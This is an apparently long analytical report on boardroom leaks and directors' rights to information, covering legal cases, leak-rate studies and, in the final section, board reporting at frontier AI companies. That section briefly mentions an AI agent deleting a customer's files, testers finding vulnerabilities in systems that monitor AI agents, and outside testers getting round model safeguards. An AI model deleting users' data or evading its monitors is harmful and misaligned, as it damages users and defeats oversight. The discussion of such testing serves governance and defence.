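Dow Chemical acted much faster. In early 2007 a British newspaper reported that investors were preparing to buy the company, and Dow denied having discussed a buyout. According to Dow Chemical (2007), it first received information about misconduct on Tuesday 10 April. It told the board on Wednesday, and on Thursday it dismissed two senior employees for unauthorised discussions with third parties about an acquisition of Dow. They were Romeo Kreinberg, who ran its plastics and chemicals business, and Pedro Reinhard, a former finance chief who was still a paid adviser and a director.

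Dow could do this because Reinhard was an employee. Dow Chemical's *Form 8-K* (2007), a filing with the SEC, reported that the board had authorised ending his employment. The board could not remove him as a director, just as HP's board could not remove Keyworth, so it had to wait for the shareholders' meeting on 10 May. It nominated every current director except Reinhard and set the size of the new board at 11, so that his departure left no vacancy.

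Both men sued, demanding a total of $675 million for defamation and other wrongs, and Dow sued to recover $50.9 million in bonuses. In the settlement, the men acknowledged taking part in talks that the board had not authorised and accepted that the board's response had been appropriate. Dow paid nothing for the defamation claims, and both men gave up some of the shares they had sought.

Someone brought Dow the information, so it did not need to spy on anyone. It accused the men of holding talks, not of handing over documents, and the settlement did not establish which board secrets, if any, they revealed. Dow is therefore an uncertain example of a board leak, but a good one of a quick and, as far as anyone knows, lawful response. However, two days left little time to hear the executives' side, and publicly accusing them could have been very expensive if the information had been wrong.

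### What a board can do to a leaker

Apart from dismissing a director who is also an employee, a company has six main sanctions. The table describes Delaware law.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | How fast | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to resign | The other directors, but the leaker can refuse | The same day | Low if the director goes quietly |
| Refusal to renominate | The board | At the next election, usually within a year | Low, unless a shareholder nominates the director again |
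| Advance resignation letter | The board, if the letter is binding | Days, or much longer if the director disputes it | High if there is a dispute |
| Removal by shareholders | Usually the holders of a majority of the votes | A day at some private companies, often months at listed ones | High at a listed company |
| Removal by a court | The Court of Chancery, after a conviction or a judgment of disloyalty | Often years | High |
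| Damages | A court, if the company sues and proves a loss | Often years | Very high, since board disputes become evidence |

Boards normally begin by asking the director to resign. If the director refuses, they usually wait for the next election, according to Katz. This is cheap and discreet but can take a long time. On a staggered board, only some of the seats, typically a third, come up for election each year, so a leaker might stay for almost three years. An activist with enough support can also put the same person back on the board.

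An advance resignation letter is meant to avoid the wait. Directors sign it on joining the board, promising to resign if they break the confidentiality policy. Delaware's statute expressly allows an irrevocable resignation only if the trigger is failing to win enough votes for re-election. Both Practical Law and Akin Gump think it unclear whether a letter about leaks would bind a director who had a change of mind. The parties must also agree who decides whether a leak took place. If the board decides, the majority could use the letter to expel a critic, and if a court decides, the letter saves little time. An outside arbitrator with a short deadline would be a sensible compromise.

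Katz also suggests a bylaw that makes anyone who has violated the policy, in the board's judgement, ineligible to serve. However, Katz and McIntosh (2014) report in *Corporate Governance Update* that ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote, had warned that it might oppose directors who adopted restrictive qualification bylaws without shareholders' approval, because these bylaws limit whom shareholders can elect. ISS has a point, since shareholders may have elected the director because they distrust the rest of the board.

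A small group of shareholders can remove a director quickly. FairXchange's shareholders removed Weiss the day after he demanded documents, though he had not leaked anything. At a listed company, someone has to call a meeting and campaign for votes, and if the board is staggered, shareholders normally need a good reason to remove a director before the term ends.

Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a director only after another case has ended in a judgment that the director was disloyal or a conviction for a felony connected with the director's duties. It must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. German law is more practical because a simple majority of the supervisory board can ask a court to remove a member for good cause, which leaves the decision to someone outside the board.

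Damages are the weakest remedy for most leaks because the company has to prove a measurable loss, which Shocking Technologies could not do. Stokdyk and colleagues also warn that suing a director is likely to bring bad publicity and expose the company's internal disputes.

Most boards will therefore have to work with a suspected leaker for months. They can move sensitive subjects to a committee that excludes the suspected director, but that director still has a vote and a broad right to the company's information.

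## When a director may be kept uninformed

A Delaware board usually cannot stop sharing information with a member it suspects of leaking. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, Laster (2013) repeated earlier judges' description of a director's right to company information as "essentially unfettered". Directors may see whatever their colleagues see, including the board's legal advice.

A director's right to information comes from the director's duties. Shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the company, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing a danger that the company had hidden from them. Laster quoted *Henshaw v. American Cement*, a 1969 case about a director whom the company distrusted, in which the court called the right "correlative with his duty to protect and preserve the corporation".

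### The duty to find out

Directors must also seek information that nobody has offered them. This rule comes from a lawsuit over Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the mid-1990s after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. William Allen, the Delaware Court of Chancery judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. But he wrote that directors must attempt in good faith to ensure that the company has reporting systems that bring "timely, accurate information" to senior managers and the board (quoted in McLaughlin and McGovern 2020). Directors can breach this duty by failing to set up such a system or by consciously ignoring one they have set up.

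Shareholders seldom win these cases. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's view that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the bad faith required for liability. The bank had a reporting system, and its directors won even though the system had not worked.

The directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had no such system for food safety, according to the shareholder who sued them. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) recounts that in 2015 listeria in the company's products sickened many customers and killed three, and the company recalled everything it had sold. Managers had received positive listeria tests, but the complaint alleged that the results never reached the board. The board also had no food safety committee, no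 regular process for managers to report on the subject and no schedule for discussing it, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra.

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, let the case go ahead. Blue Bell had followed federal food safety rules, but that did not show that its board was monitoring anything. For a company that made only ice cream, contamination was about the most important risk it faced, and the board had to "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to learn about it. Jones Day, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), did not consider this a big change in the law.

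The standard is low, and it leaves boards free to design their own systems. Blue Bell's directors could have assigned food safety to a committee of three, with the other directors reading only its summaries. But they could hardly have defended having no system by saying that a director might tell a reporter about the listeria. Fear of leaks can justify limiting how many directors see the details of a central risk, but at least one director has to see them.

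### Three exceptions

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of OTK, its largest shareholder. He also sat on a board committee that was considering the company's options. In March 2013 OTK announced it would nominate seven candidates for the board's eight seats. The other directors then began working on a deal without telling Kalisman. When he asked, the company's lawyer said no transaction was under consideration.

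On Friday 29 March, Kalisman learned that the board would vote the next day on a deal to transfer one of Morgans' best-known hotels, the Delano in Miami Beach, to a firm controlled by another director, Ronald Burkle. He received 14 documents that day, totaling more than 460 pages. On Saturday his fellow committee members formed a subcommittee of everyone but him, and the board approved the deal over his objection. He sued, and asked for the legal advice the others had received.

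Laster gave the dissident director access to everything from before the Saturday meetings. Wachtell Lipton, which usually defends boards, conceded in *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) that the court had largely sided with him. In May the court also temporarily blocked the deal, partly because the directors had had so little notice.

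The ruling set out three exceptions to a director's right to information. All three concern privileged information, so none clearly allows a company to withhold ordinary business records such as sales figures or test results.

A company can withhold legal advice from a director under a prior agreement, such as a term in the contract that gives an investor its board seat, but it cannot impose such a term on a sitting director who has not agreed to it. Laster left open how much of the right to information a director may give up. A promise not to see the lawyers' advice on a dispute with the director's own sponsor seems reasonable, but a promise never to ask about the company's main dangers would conflict with the duty in *Caremark*.

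The board can also form a special committee of directors to handle a matter in which a colleague has a conflict of interest, such as an investigation of that colleague or a deal with the colleague's sponsor. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself, at least for as long as its work requires. But the board has to form the committee openly and with the excluded director's knowledge, and forming it does not make earlier advice secret. The court did not decide how often a committee must brief the other directors, or whether it can still withhold information after it finishes its work.

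The last exception is for sufficient adversity. Once a director and the company are so opposed that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers, the company can withhold the lawyers' advice about the dispute, but it must still share their advice on everything else. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court Addresses the Information Rights of Designated Directors When Conflict Arises* (2018), the same court applied this exception at the broadcaster CBS, whose directors were fighting its controlling shareholder. The directors the shareholder had chosen could not see certain categories of information about the conflict.

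A board that hides a conflict may lose this exception. Tension at Morgans probably began in mid-March, when OTK announced its candidates. But because the other directors had misled Kalisman, Laster refused to treat him as an opponent until the Saturday meetings, when they acted openly. If they had told him two weeks earlier that they were negotiating without him, they might have kept much more of the advice secret.

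Morgans also argued that Kalisman would use the advice to harm the company and pass it to OTK. Laster replied that fear of a leak is no reason to refuse a director information, because the company can sue if the leak happens. That remedy looks weak after *Shocking Technologies*. Laster accepted that "concrete evidence" of a plan to misuse the information might change the result. Kalisman had weakened the argument by promising not to show privileged documents to OTK and proposing a category of papers that only he would see.

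### Market Basket's executive committee

Thirteen years later, the same judge ruled in favor of a board that had excluded a director because the others expected him to leak. The case, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), concerned Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with 90 stores and more than 30,000 employees. Its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, owned about 28% of the company, and his three sisters together owned about 61%.

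In 2014, the board dismissed Demoulas while his cousins controlled it. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the shops, and the business came close to bankruptcy before Demoulas and his sisters bought out the cousins. He denied any involvement in the walkout, but Laster did not believe him.

Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters put three outside directors on the board, Steven Collins, Jay Hachigian and Michael Keyes. In spring 2025 these directors heard from two people that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. One was a nephew of Demoulas who worked for the company. Hachigian admitted that he had no way to check the reports. The directors wanted to suspend Demoulas before he could organise another walkout, so they had to keep their plan from him.

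Demoulas was not a director, but Bill Shea, his closest friend on the board, was. In August 2024 Shea helped Hachigian settle on a list of changes to request from Demoulas and promised at least three times to support it. Demoulas knew about the list before the board gave it to him, and Laster concluded that only Shea could have told him. The three directors therefore had a reason to worry about Shea besides his friendship with Demoulas.

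On 16 May 2025, in a telephone meeting of the full board, they voted to create an executive committee made up of themselves, with all the board's powers. Shea objected that it seemed designed to keep information from him and from Demoulas. Hachigian took this as an admission that Shea would have told Demoulas everything. The objection was weak evidence of that, because any director would complain about losing access, though it was odd for Shea to complain on Demoulas's behalf too.

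The committee suspended Demoulas with pay later that month. The full board ratified the decision on 30 May. Shea abstained from that vote, so he learned of the suspension within two weeks of losing access. The sisters removed Shea from the board on 7 August, and the three remaining directors dismissed Demoulas in September.

Demoulas argued that they had wrongly excluded Shea. Laster agreed that a director's most fundamental right is to take part in the board's deliberations, and said that forming a committee purely out of animosity could be bad faith. Otherwise he applied the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed directors who act honestly and without a conflict of interest. The three directors sincerely and rationally believed that Shea would pass information to Demoulas and harm the company. They did not have to prove that he would, and Laster accepted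 that they might have been wrong.

This is hard to reconcile with *Kalisman*, in which fear of a leak was not enough to justify keeping a director uninformed. The difference is partly that Market Basket's directors formed their committee openly, while Morgans' directors refused to tell Kalisman what they were doing. The lawsuits also sought different things. Kalisman sued for documents, but Shea never did, and Demoulas, not Shea, challenged the committee's actions. If Shea had asked, a judge might still have ordered the committee to show him some of its papers.

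Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* concludes that directors may use an executive committee to exclude a colleague if they have a rational basis, such as a belief that the colleague may share confidential information with an adversary. A majority that merely dislikes a critic could easily claim to believe this, and the critic would have trouble proving otherwise. At Market Basket, later events made the belief look reasonable. Demoulas's personal lawyer, whom an earlier board had made corporate secretary, passed confidential board papers to one of his associates, and Shea spoke to the Boston Globe on his behalf. Laster did not say which secrets, if any, Shea gave the newspaper.

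In his ruling, Laster put the length of Shea's exclusion at five months, but the dates he gave for the committee's creation and Shea's removal are less than three months apart. He may have been counting from March, when the others replaced Shea as chairman. Either way, he upheld the exclusion because the reason for it lasted throughout. Demoulas was still fighting the board, and Shea might have helped him.

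A longer exclusion could be unlawful. In an article that Laster quoted, he and Zeberkiewicz wrote that a director may have "powerful equitable arguments" after being excluded for an extended period by a committee that does the whole board's job. Delaware's statute puts the board in charge of the company, and a permanent committee of the majority would make the other seats meaningless. The director's case would be especially strong once the original reason for the exclusion no longer applied. Laster set no time limit, and because Shea's exclusion was short, these remarks do not bind later judges. A cautious board would give the committee one task instead of all the board's powers, and would vote every few months on whether to keep the committee.

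### Boards cleared for classified information

American defence contractors withhold classified information from some directors without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the federal rules for companies that handle classified information, a contractor's top executive must hold a security clearance. The government decides which directors also need one, and the board passes an exclusion resolution for the rest. The resolution names each of these directors and records that they will not have access to classified information, do not need it and cannot harm the company's performance of classified contracts. Federal law forbids the company to show classified papers to anyone without a clearance, so an excluded director cannot use Delaware case law to obtain them.

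Foreign ownership complicates this, because owners normally choose the directors. The government requires stricter arrangements as the owner's power grows. If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a resolution to keep it away from classified information may be enough. If it has a seat but not control, the company signs a security control agreement. If it controls the company, the usual choice is between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement.

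Under either kind of security agreement, the foreign owner's representatives sit on the board as "inside directors" and take part in ordinary business, but they cannot see classified information. The board also has "outside directors", who are American citizens with clearances and no previous ties to the owner. The government must approve them, and under a special security agreement they must outnumber the inside directors. The outside directors and any cleared executives on the board form a government security committee, which oversees how the company protects classified information and export-controlled technology. BAE Systems, a British company, owns its large American subsidiary under a special security agreement.

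Under a proxy agreement, again with the government's approval, the owner gives its votes to at least three cleared American citizens. They become directors and run the company largely without the owner, which keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling the business, merging it or putting it into bankruptcy. In exchange, the company can work on the most sensitive secrets without the extra permission that a company under a special security agreement may need.

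Inside directors can see a business's results without always seeing what caused them. Mike Turner, then BAE's chief executive, said in 2006 that he and his British colleagues saw the American subsidiary's financial results but could not see many of its technologies and programmes. This matters most when a secret project goes wrong. Lockheed Martin, which is American-owned, has a board committee of cleared directors for its classified business. It reported about $1.7 billion in losses on classified programmes for the last quarter of 2024. A director without a clearance could see the size of such a loss, but would have to rely on cleared colleagues to judge whether the managers were to blame.

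Relying on those colleagues carries little legal risk, since Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's reports. The practical drawbacks are greater. Directors who do not know what a project is for cannot ask good questions about it or tell whether it is kept secret to protect the country or to hide a manager's mistake. The cleared directors may also grow close to the executives and officials they meet in private, and nobody else on the board can easily challenge them. A committee of several cleared directors with different backgrounds reduces that risk more than a single trusted director would.

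These arrangements still have an advantage over Market Basket's committee. The company agrees to the terms before any quarrel starts, so nobody has to accuse a colleague of disloyalty, and the excluded directors know which subject is withheld from them and who oversees it on their behalf. A company could use a similar committee to protect its trade secrets, though without the government's background checks and inspections.

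### Concealment from the board

Excluding a director is different from concealing information from the board. When a board openly excludes a director, they can object, sue or complain to the shareholders, and the other directors still have the information. When an executive or a single director conceals something, the board may not know there is anything to ask about.

*Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Francesco Costa (Appellant)* (Briggs, 2026) is the UK Supreme Court's judgment of 14 July 2026 in a case of this kind. Spring Media, an English company that provides creative services to fashion and beauty brands, had agreed with its shareholders to work in good faith towards a sale by the end of 2019. The board left the sale to its chairman, Francesco Costa, who set out to delay it because he thought waiting would bring a better price. He kept all but one of the other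 directors out of the process, aggressively rebuffed their questions and let them think the company was honouring the agreement. The pandemic then ruined the business's prospects, and no profitable sale took place.

The trial judge found that Costa sincerely believed he was helping the company, and summed up his attitude as "they will thank me in the long run". The judge therefore held that Costa had not broken his duty to promote the company's success, which English law defines by what a director "considers, in good faith," to be best. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Briggs conceded that a strict grammatical reading of the statute favoured Costa, but held that directors must act, as well as think, in good faith. A director who disagrees with the board's strategy has to tell the other directors and try to persuade them. The other directors were "the human manifestation of the Company",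 so Costa had hidden his plan from the company by hiding it from them. The court left in place an order that he buy a shareholder's 22% stake at its value at the end of 2019.

The ruling does not bind Delaware judges, and it concerns one director who worked against a strategy the board had already adopted. It does not decide when a majority may exclude a minority. But its reasoning would also make it hard for a chief executive who sits on the board to justify hiding a serious problem because directors might leak it. An executive with that worry could take it to the chairman or ask the board to form a committee. An executive who decides alone that no one on the board should know takes that decision away from the board.

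Delaware law also requires directors to be candid with each other, but it allows some surprises. In *Bäcker v. Palisades* (2021), a company's founder who had lost his job as chief executive asked his colleagues to study draft resolutions that he knew the board would never consider. He needed another director to attend for the meeting to be valid, and once it began, he and his father voted to put him back in charge. Delaware's highest court held that the deception made those votes open to challenge. But directors need not announce in advance what they will raise at a regular meeting, so Market Basket's three directors could present their list of changes without first showing it to Carleton, another director, as long as they let him debate it at the meeting.

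An executive can also control what a board knows without lying to it. Laster recalled the sale of Columbia Pipeline, whose chief executive met the directors one at a time. The chief executive told three of them that a buyer was still interested, but the full board heard little about the talks until its next scheduled meeting, weeks later. Directors cannot hear each other's questions in private meetings, and each may assume that a colleague has been told more.

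Demoulas kept information from his board more openly. He gave Market Basket's directors annual budgets while a lender required them, but stopped once the company had repaid the loan. He refused to bring other managers to board meetings despite repeated requests, and the directors heard about a new site in Maine only minutes before the public did. He also paid employees $15 million in bonuses without telling the board. Demoulas had withheld information from the whole board for years, whereas Shea's exclusion lasted less than three months and left three directors fully informed.

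## How often boards leak: what can be measured

Market Basket's directors excluded Bill Shea because they thought he would leak, and the court did not ask how likely that was. Nobody knows what proportion of directors leak in a given year. Researchers have looked for signs of leaks in share prices, prosecutions and competitors' products, but most of what they have found has other possible explanations.

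### Why nobody knows the rate

To calculate a leak rate, a researcher would need to know how many leaks there were and how many there could have been. Newspaper stories reveal only some leaks. A director who briefs a sponsor or a competitor leaves little evidence, and boards that catch a leaker seldom announce it. In *A Tremendous Insult*, Gerut (2019) reports that Holly Gregory, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, thinks boards very rarely take action against their own members. Usually the chairman speaks privately to the director.

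Even a published leak may have no known source. Roy Dunbar, a director of several large companies, told Gerut about a board meeting that ended at 1 p.m. By 4 p.m. the Wall Street Journal had a detailed story about it online, and the board never found out who leaked it. Takeover talks also involve bankers and lawyers, so not every takeover story is a board leak, but Dunbar warns against assuming that the advisers were the source. HP's investigators traced most of the company's leaks, but their methods led to criminal charges.

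Nobody counts the secrets that directors keep, either, so press reports can't show what share of confidential matters leak. A board that discusses 50 confidential matters in a year and has one reported in the press has done much better than a board that has one of two reported, but a newspaper archive would show one leak for each.

Surveys have covered the investigation of leakers and the amount of board material that could leak, but not how often directors leak. Computerwoche's *Survey finds support for surveillance by HP board* described a Ponemon study carried out after the HP scandal. About 85% of respondents thought that protecting confidential company information mattered more than a board member's privacy, and over 80% said their boards had no policy on members' privacy rights. According to FindLaw, Thomson Reuters asked more than 125 company lawyers and secretaries about their board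 papers. A quarter of them produced over 100 sets a year, and the average set ran to 179 pages.

An anonymous survey could ask directors whether they have leaked. It would probably still miss many leaks to sponsors, because constituent directors may not regard these as leaks.

### Share prices after an activist joins the board

Coffee, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Activist Directors and Agency Costs*, studied 475 settlements from 2000 to 2015 in which American companies gave activist investors seats on their boards. They wanted to know whether share prices then began to move before the companies announced important news on Form 8-K. For each filing they calculated a leakage ratio:

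leakage = (price change from five days before the filing to the day before it) ÷ (price change from five days before the filing to the day of the filing)

If a share costs $10 five days before the filing, $11 the day before and $12 on the day, about half of the rise came early, so leakage is about 50%. Coffee and colleagues compared the change in leakage after the new director arrived with the change at similar companies over the same period. They excluded the three weeks on either side of the appointment so that news of the settlement would not affect the result.

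In their main model, leakage rose by 7.5 percentage points more at the companies with activist directors over the following four months. In a second model, which left out filings with a ratio below 0% or above 100%, the rise was 25 points. Such ratios occur when the price reverses direction. The article's opening summary gives only the larger estimate. They found no significant increase over a full year.

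Coffee and colleagues compared the same companies before and after activists joined their boards, and found that the leakage ratio rose from about 67% to 72%. The new directors cannot have caused the leakage measured before they joined. Companies generally have four business days to file a Form 8-K, so some of the news may already have been public before the filing, and investors can sometimes guess what is coming. The ratio therefore measures how early prices move, for whatever reason, and a rise in it does not show what percentage of activist directors leak.

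The figures give little support to Coffee and colleagues' further conclusion that hedge fund employees were responsible for the increase. In the main model, leakage rose by 7.6 points when an employee of the activist joined the board and by 7.3 points when only outsiders did. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. In the second model, the estimate was higher when only outsiders joined.

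The results on confidentiality agreements are also mixed. Only 92 of the 475 settlements expressly restricted information sharing. Leakage rose more at companies without such a restriction in both models, but this pattern reversed when Coffee and colleagues instead used companies that activists had targeted without winning a settlement as the comparison group. They did not claim that the restrictions prevented leaks. Funds that agree to a restriction may already be more discreet.

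Becht (2019) offered the most serious objection. Activists often push companies into mergers, and share prices tend to move more before merger announcements than before other news. An activist director could therefore raise the average by changing what the company announces, without leaking anything. Coffee and colleagues had matched filings by broad legal category, which helps, but one category can include both a merger and a routine contract. Becht saw "no direct evidence" that the activists' employees were leaking.

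Kamar (2017), in *Comments on Coffee, Jackson, Mitts & Bishop*, noted that in an earlier draft, the companies with settlements had about 17 points less leakage than the comparison group before the new directors arrived. About two-thirds of the 25-point rise therefore only brought them level with other companies. Kamar also asked whether the existing directors might have done the trading.

Trading in options gives the leak theory some independent support. An option loses its value if the news comes too late, so a buyer needs to know roughly when it will arrive as well as whether it is good or bad. Coffee and colleagues found that options trading increased after activists joined boards, in a pattern that suggested advance knowledge. Some of this knowledge plausibly came from directors, but the study cannot show how many of them leaked, or whether a particular director had permission to share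 the information.

Activists without a board seat can also tip off allies. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* identifies large investors who seem to have known that an activist was about to announce a stake in a company. Such a tip is not a board leak, because the activist is revealing its own plans rather than the company's secrets.

### People caught passing tips

Prosecutions provide much more direct evidence. *Information networks* (Ahern, 2017) uses documents from insider trading cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought between 2009 and 2013. It identifies 622 people in 183 networks, who shared 1,139 tips. One network of 50 people centred on Rajaratnam, the hedge fund manager whom Gupta tipped off.

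Of the 622 people, 24, or about 4%, were board members. The cases also involved 24 attorneys, 83 other top executives and 59 lower-level employees, including eight secretaries. The 24 board members may not all have leaked, since Ahern also counted people who received tips. Companies have far more employees than directors, so despite directors' small share of the cases, a typical director may still be much more likely than a typical employee to pass on a secret.

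These cases document leaks, or at least detailed allegations of leaks by the authorities, but their main weakness is that they include only people who were caught. Ahern thinks his sample has too many wealthy executives and fund managers, whose large trades attract attention, and too few small opportunists. He cites an estimate that illegal trading precedes 25% of merger announcements, but that figure covers leaks from anyone who knew about a deal, not just directors. His cases also leave out disclosures that nobody traded on, such as most leaks to reporters.

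Ahern's evidence is more useful for showing whom people tell. Of 461 pairs of people who gave and received tips, 23% were relatives, 35% were friends and 35% knew each other through business, with some pairs in more than one group. Half of the pairs whose addresses he could compare lived within about 26 miles of each other. Information passed through three links, on average, before professional investors made up most of the recipients. A board that looks only for directors with ties to hedge funds could easily miss leaks to relatives and friends.

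### Directors shared by competitors

Interlocks are easier to count than leaks because listed companies publish their directors' names. *Board Connections, Firm Profitability, and Product Market Actions* (Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas, 2026) found 1,493 new cases between 1999 and 2018 in which a company began sharing a director with another that sold similar products. It also found 4,085 indirect connections, in which directors of the two companies sat together on a third company's board.

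They compared each newly connected company with a similar one in the same industry. Over the next three years, the connected company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose 0.8 percentage points more after a direct connection and 0.4 points more after an indirect one. Supermarket scanner data on 2.7 million products showed a similar pattern. After a direct connection, a company's prices rose 0.22 points a quarter faster in categories where it competed with the connected company than in its other categories. It also introduced about two fewer new products a quarter.

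A company expecting good years may find it easier to recruit an experienced director from its own industry, which could explain the higher profits. Gopalan and colleagues therefore looked separately at connections the company did not create, such as when one of its directors already sits on another company's board and that board appoints a director from one of the company's competitors. Profits rose by a similar amount in these cases. This weakens the objection, but it does not show what the directors said to each other. A shared director could advise both companies to avoid a price war without disclosing any secrets.

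Gopalan and colleagues also checked criminal cases. About 0.058% of directly connected pairs had an active case that ended in a conviction for collusion, compared with 0.004% of pairs three steps apart in the network. Even the higher figure is fewer than one pair in 1,700. Herrera Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager (2025) also linked shared leadership to collusion and reported that close competition between the companies did not explain the link.

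Cabezon and Hoberg (2026), in *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, came closer to tracking confidential information itself. They studied 4,260 American companies from 1990 to 2019, 18.3% of which shared a director with at least one direct competitor. They searched annual reports for 699 technologies and recorded when each company first mentioned each one. Companies were more likely to mention a technology after their competitors had done so, especially when many of those competitors shared directors. In these closely connected markets, products became more alike and profits fell, although companies spent more on research.

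Cabezon and Hoberg's best evidence that information passed through directors comes from state laws that let companies give up their claim to business opportunities their directors discover. These laws made it less risky for a director to take an idea elsewhere, and technologies then spread faster through the networks the laws affected most. But companies can also learn about a technology from customers, conferences or new employees. In a 2023 draft, Cabezon and Hoberg got similar results when they measured directors' ties through clubs, charities, universities and other employers. They took this as support for their theory, but such ties may also be more common in close-knit industries, where ideas spread in many ways.

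Shared directors seem to raise profits in one study and lower them in the other, and a model in Cabezon and Hoberg's draft suggests how both could be true. In the model, four companies compete, and each of two technologies starts with two of them. Before development costs, a company earns about 11 units of profit if nobody shares, 8 if everyone shares, and 4 if its competitors share while it stays out. Joining a leaky network therefore helps each company once the others have joined, even though they would all earn more if nobody shared. The two studies still disagree about the effect on consumers, since Gopalan and colleagues found signs of weaker competition while Cabezon and Hoberg found signs of stronger competition.

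Other researchers are less certain that overlapping boards cause harm. *On the Purpose of New Board Overlap Enabled by Corporate Opportunity Waivers* (2026) notes that social scientists have struggled to find convincing evidence on whether overlap between rivals' boards impedes competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025) says research may benefit when rivals with related technology share a director, but warns that this may not hold in industries such as grocery retail. If information passes between two companies, both boards may have wanted to share it.

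### An illustrative calculation

None of these studies gives the probability that a particular director will leak, so the percentages in this example are made up. Suppose each of *n* people has the same probability *p* of leaking in a given year, and that one person's decision does not affect anyone else's. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so they all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the probabilities differ, the chance that everyone stays silent is the product of each person's chance of doing so.

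| Illustrative group | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 9 people at 2% each | About 17% |
| 25 people at 2% each | About 40% |
| 8 directors at 0.5% each and 1 conflicted director at 20% | About 23% |
| The same 8 directors without the conflicted one | About 4% |

The group of 25 could be nine directors plus 16 executives, lawyers, bankers and assistants who see the same papers. Showing the papers to fewer of those 16 would reduce the risk without shrinking the board.

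Shrinking the board is less attractive. Going from nine directors to five, at 2% each, lowers the chance of a leak from 17% to about 10%, but the company loses four people who might have noticed a problem. Replacing the conflicted director with an ordinary one lowers the chance from 23% to about 4% and keeps all nine seats filled. On these numbers, one conflicted director adds as much risk as about 45 ordinary ones. This result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. If conflicted directors were only slightly more likely to leak than others, removing one would reduce the risk very little.

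Directors' decisions to leak are also unlikely to be independent. Two allies on a divided board may agree to brief the same reporter, and a hostile story from one side may provoke the other to leak a reply. If nine directors, each with a 2% annual risk of leaking, always leaked together or not at all, the chance of a leak in a given year would be only 2%. If no two ever leaked in the same year, perhaps because one story was enough, the chance would be 18%. The 17% in the table is therefore close to the maximum for nine people at 2%.

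The 2% may also change, which is a more serious problem. Directors on a large board may feel safer leaking because there are more suspects, in which case adding members would raise the risk faster than the formula predicts. A fight over the chief executive could also make every director more likely to leak at the same time. An average over many quiet years would then understate the risk of a leak in a crisis, when the board most needs full information.

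## What frontier AI boards need to know and what they receive

Directors of a frontier AI company may have to decide within days whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They need details to challenge the managers who want to release it, but a competitor could use some of those details to catch up. It helps to sort the information by whether directors need it to decide and whether a competitor could use it.

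### Sorting the information

| Information | Does a director need it? | Would it help a competitor? | What the board could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Yes, including how close the model came to the company's limit | A little | Full results, without the model's dangerous answers |
| Incident reports | Yes | Usually not much | A full account of serious incidents and a count of minor ones |
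| Security weaknesses | Yes, but not how to exploit them | Yes, and they would help thieves more | Severity, possible damage and a date for the repair |
| Unreleased capabilities | Yes, once staff are using the model | Yes, by showing what is possible | Test results and planned uses |
| Research speed-up | Yes | Yes, a great deal | The estimate, its range and the main evidence |
| Training methods | Only if a method affects safety | Yes, a great deal | The effect on safety, and the method itself if necessary |
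| Model weights | No | Yes, more than anything else | Who can reach them and how the company guards them |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. No board decision requires directors to read the weights. Directors need incident reports, such as an account of an AI agent that deleted a customer's files. Such a report would usually be of little use to a competitor, but a newspaper would be more interested in it.

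Security weaknesses are fairly easy to summarise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Updates* its tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Each test lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. Directors should know that the testers succeeded, how much harm a real attacker could have done and when managers will fix the problem. They would have little use for the steps of the attack.

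Deciding what to tell the board about unreleased capabilities is harder. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so a board that hears only about launches will miss risks that have already begun. But if a briefing reveals a surprising capability and leaks, rivals will learn that it is worth trying to copy, even if they don't know how.

One document can contain nearly all of these kinds of information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models, the security of model weights and the limits of the company's monitoring. A company therefore has to decide passage by passage what to give its directors. If it withholds every document that contains a trade secret, they will also miss much of the safety information.

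### A board paper for a release decision

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a weapons-planning exercise by half or more. Its researchers give the exercise to 24 volunteers who can use the model and 24 who can only search the web. Seven succeed with the model and five without it, a 40% increase. (These figures are made up.) The managers want to launch on Tuesday. They tell the directors that the model is within the company's limit for biological risk, that its safeguards block 98% of harmful requests, and that they recommend release.

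All of this is true, but it gives a director almost nothing to question. If one more volunteer had succeeded with the model, the increase would have been 60%, well over the limit. A test with so few volunteers can hardly distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Any director could work this out from the numbers of volunteers and successes, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from those numbers about how to build the model.

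The 98% figure also needs explaining. The company might have measured it on its own list of harmful requests, while outside testers might have got round the safeguards in only two days. The directors need to know what those testers achieved and whether anyone has checked the repair, but not the exact wording that got past the safeguards.

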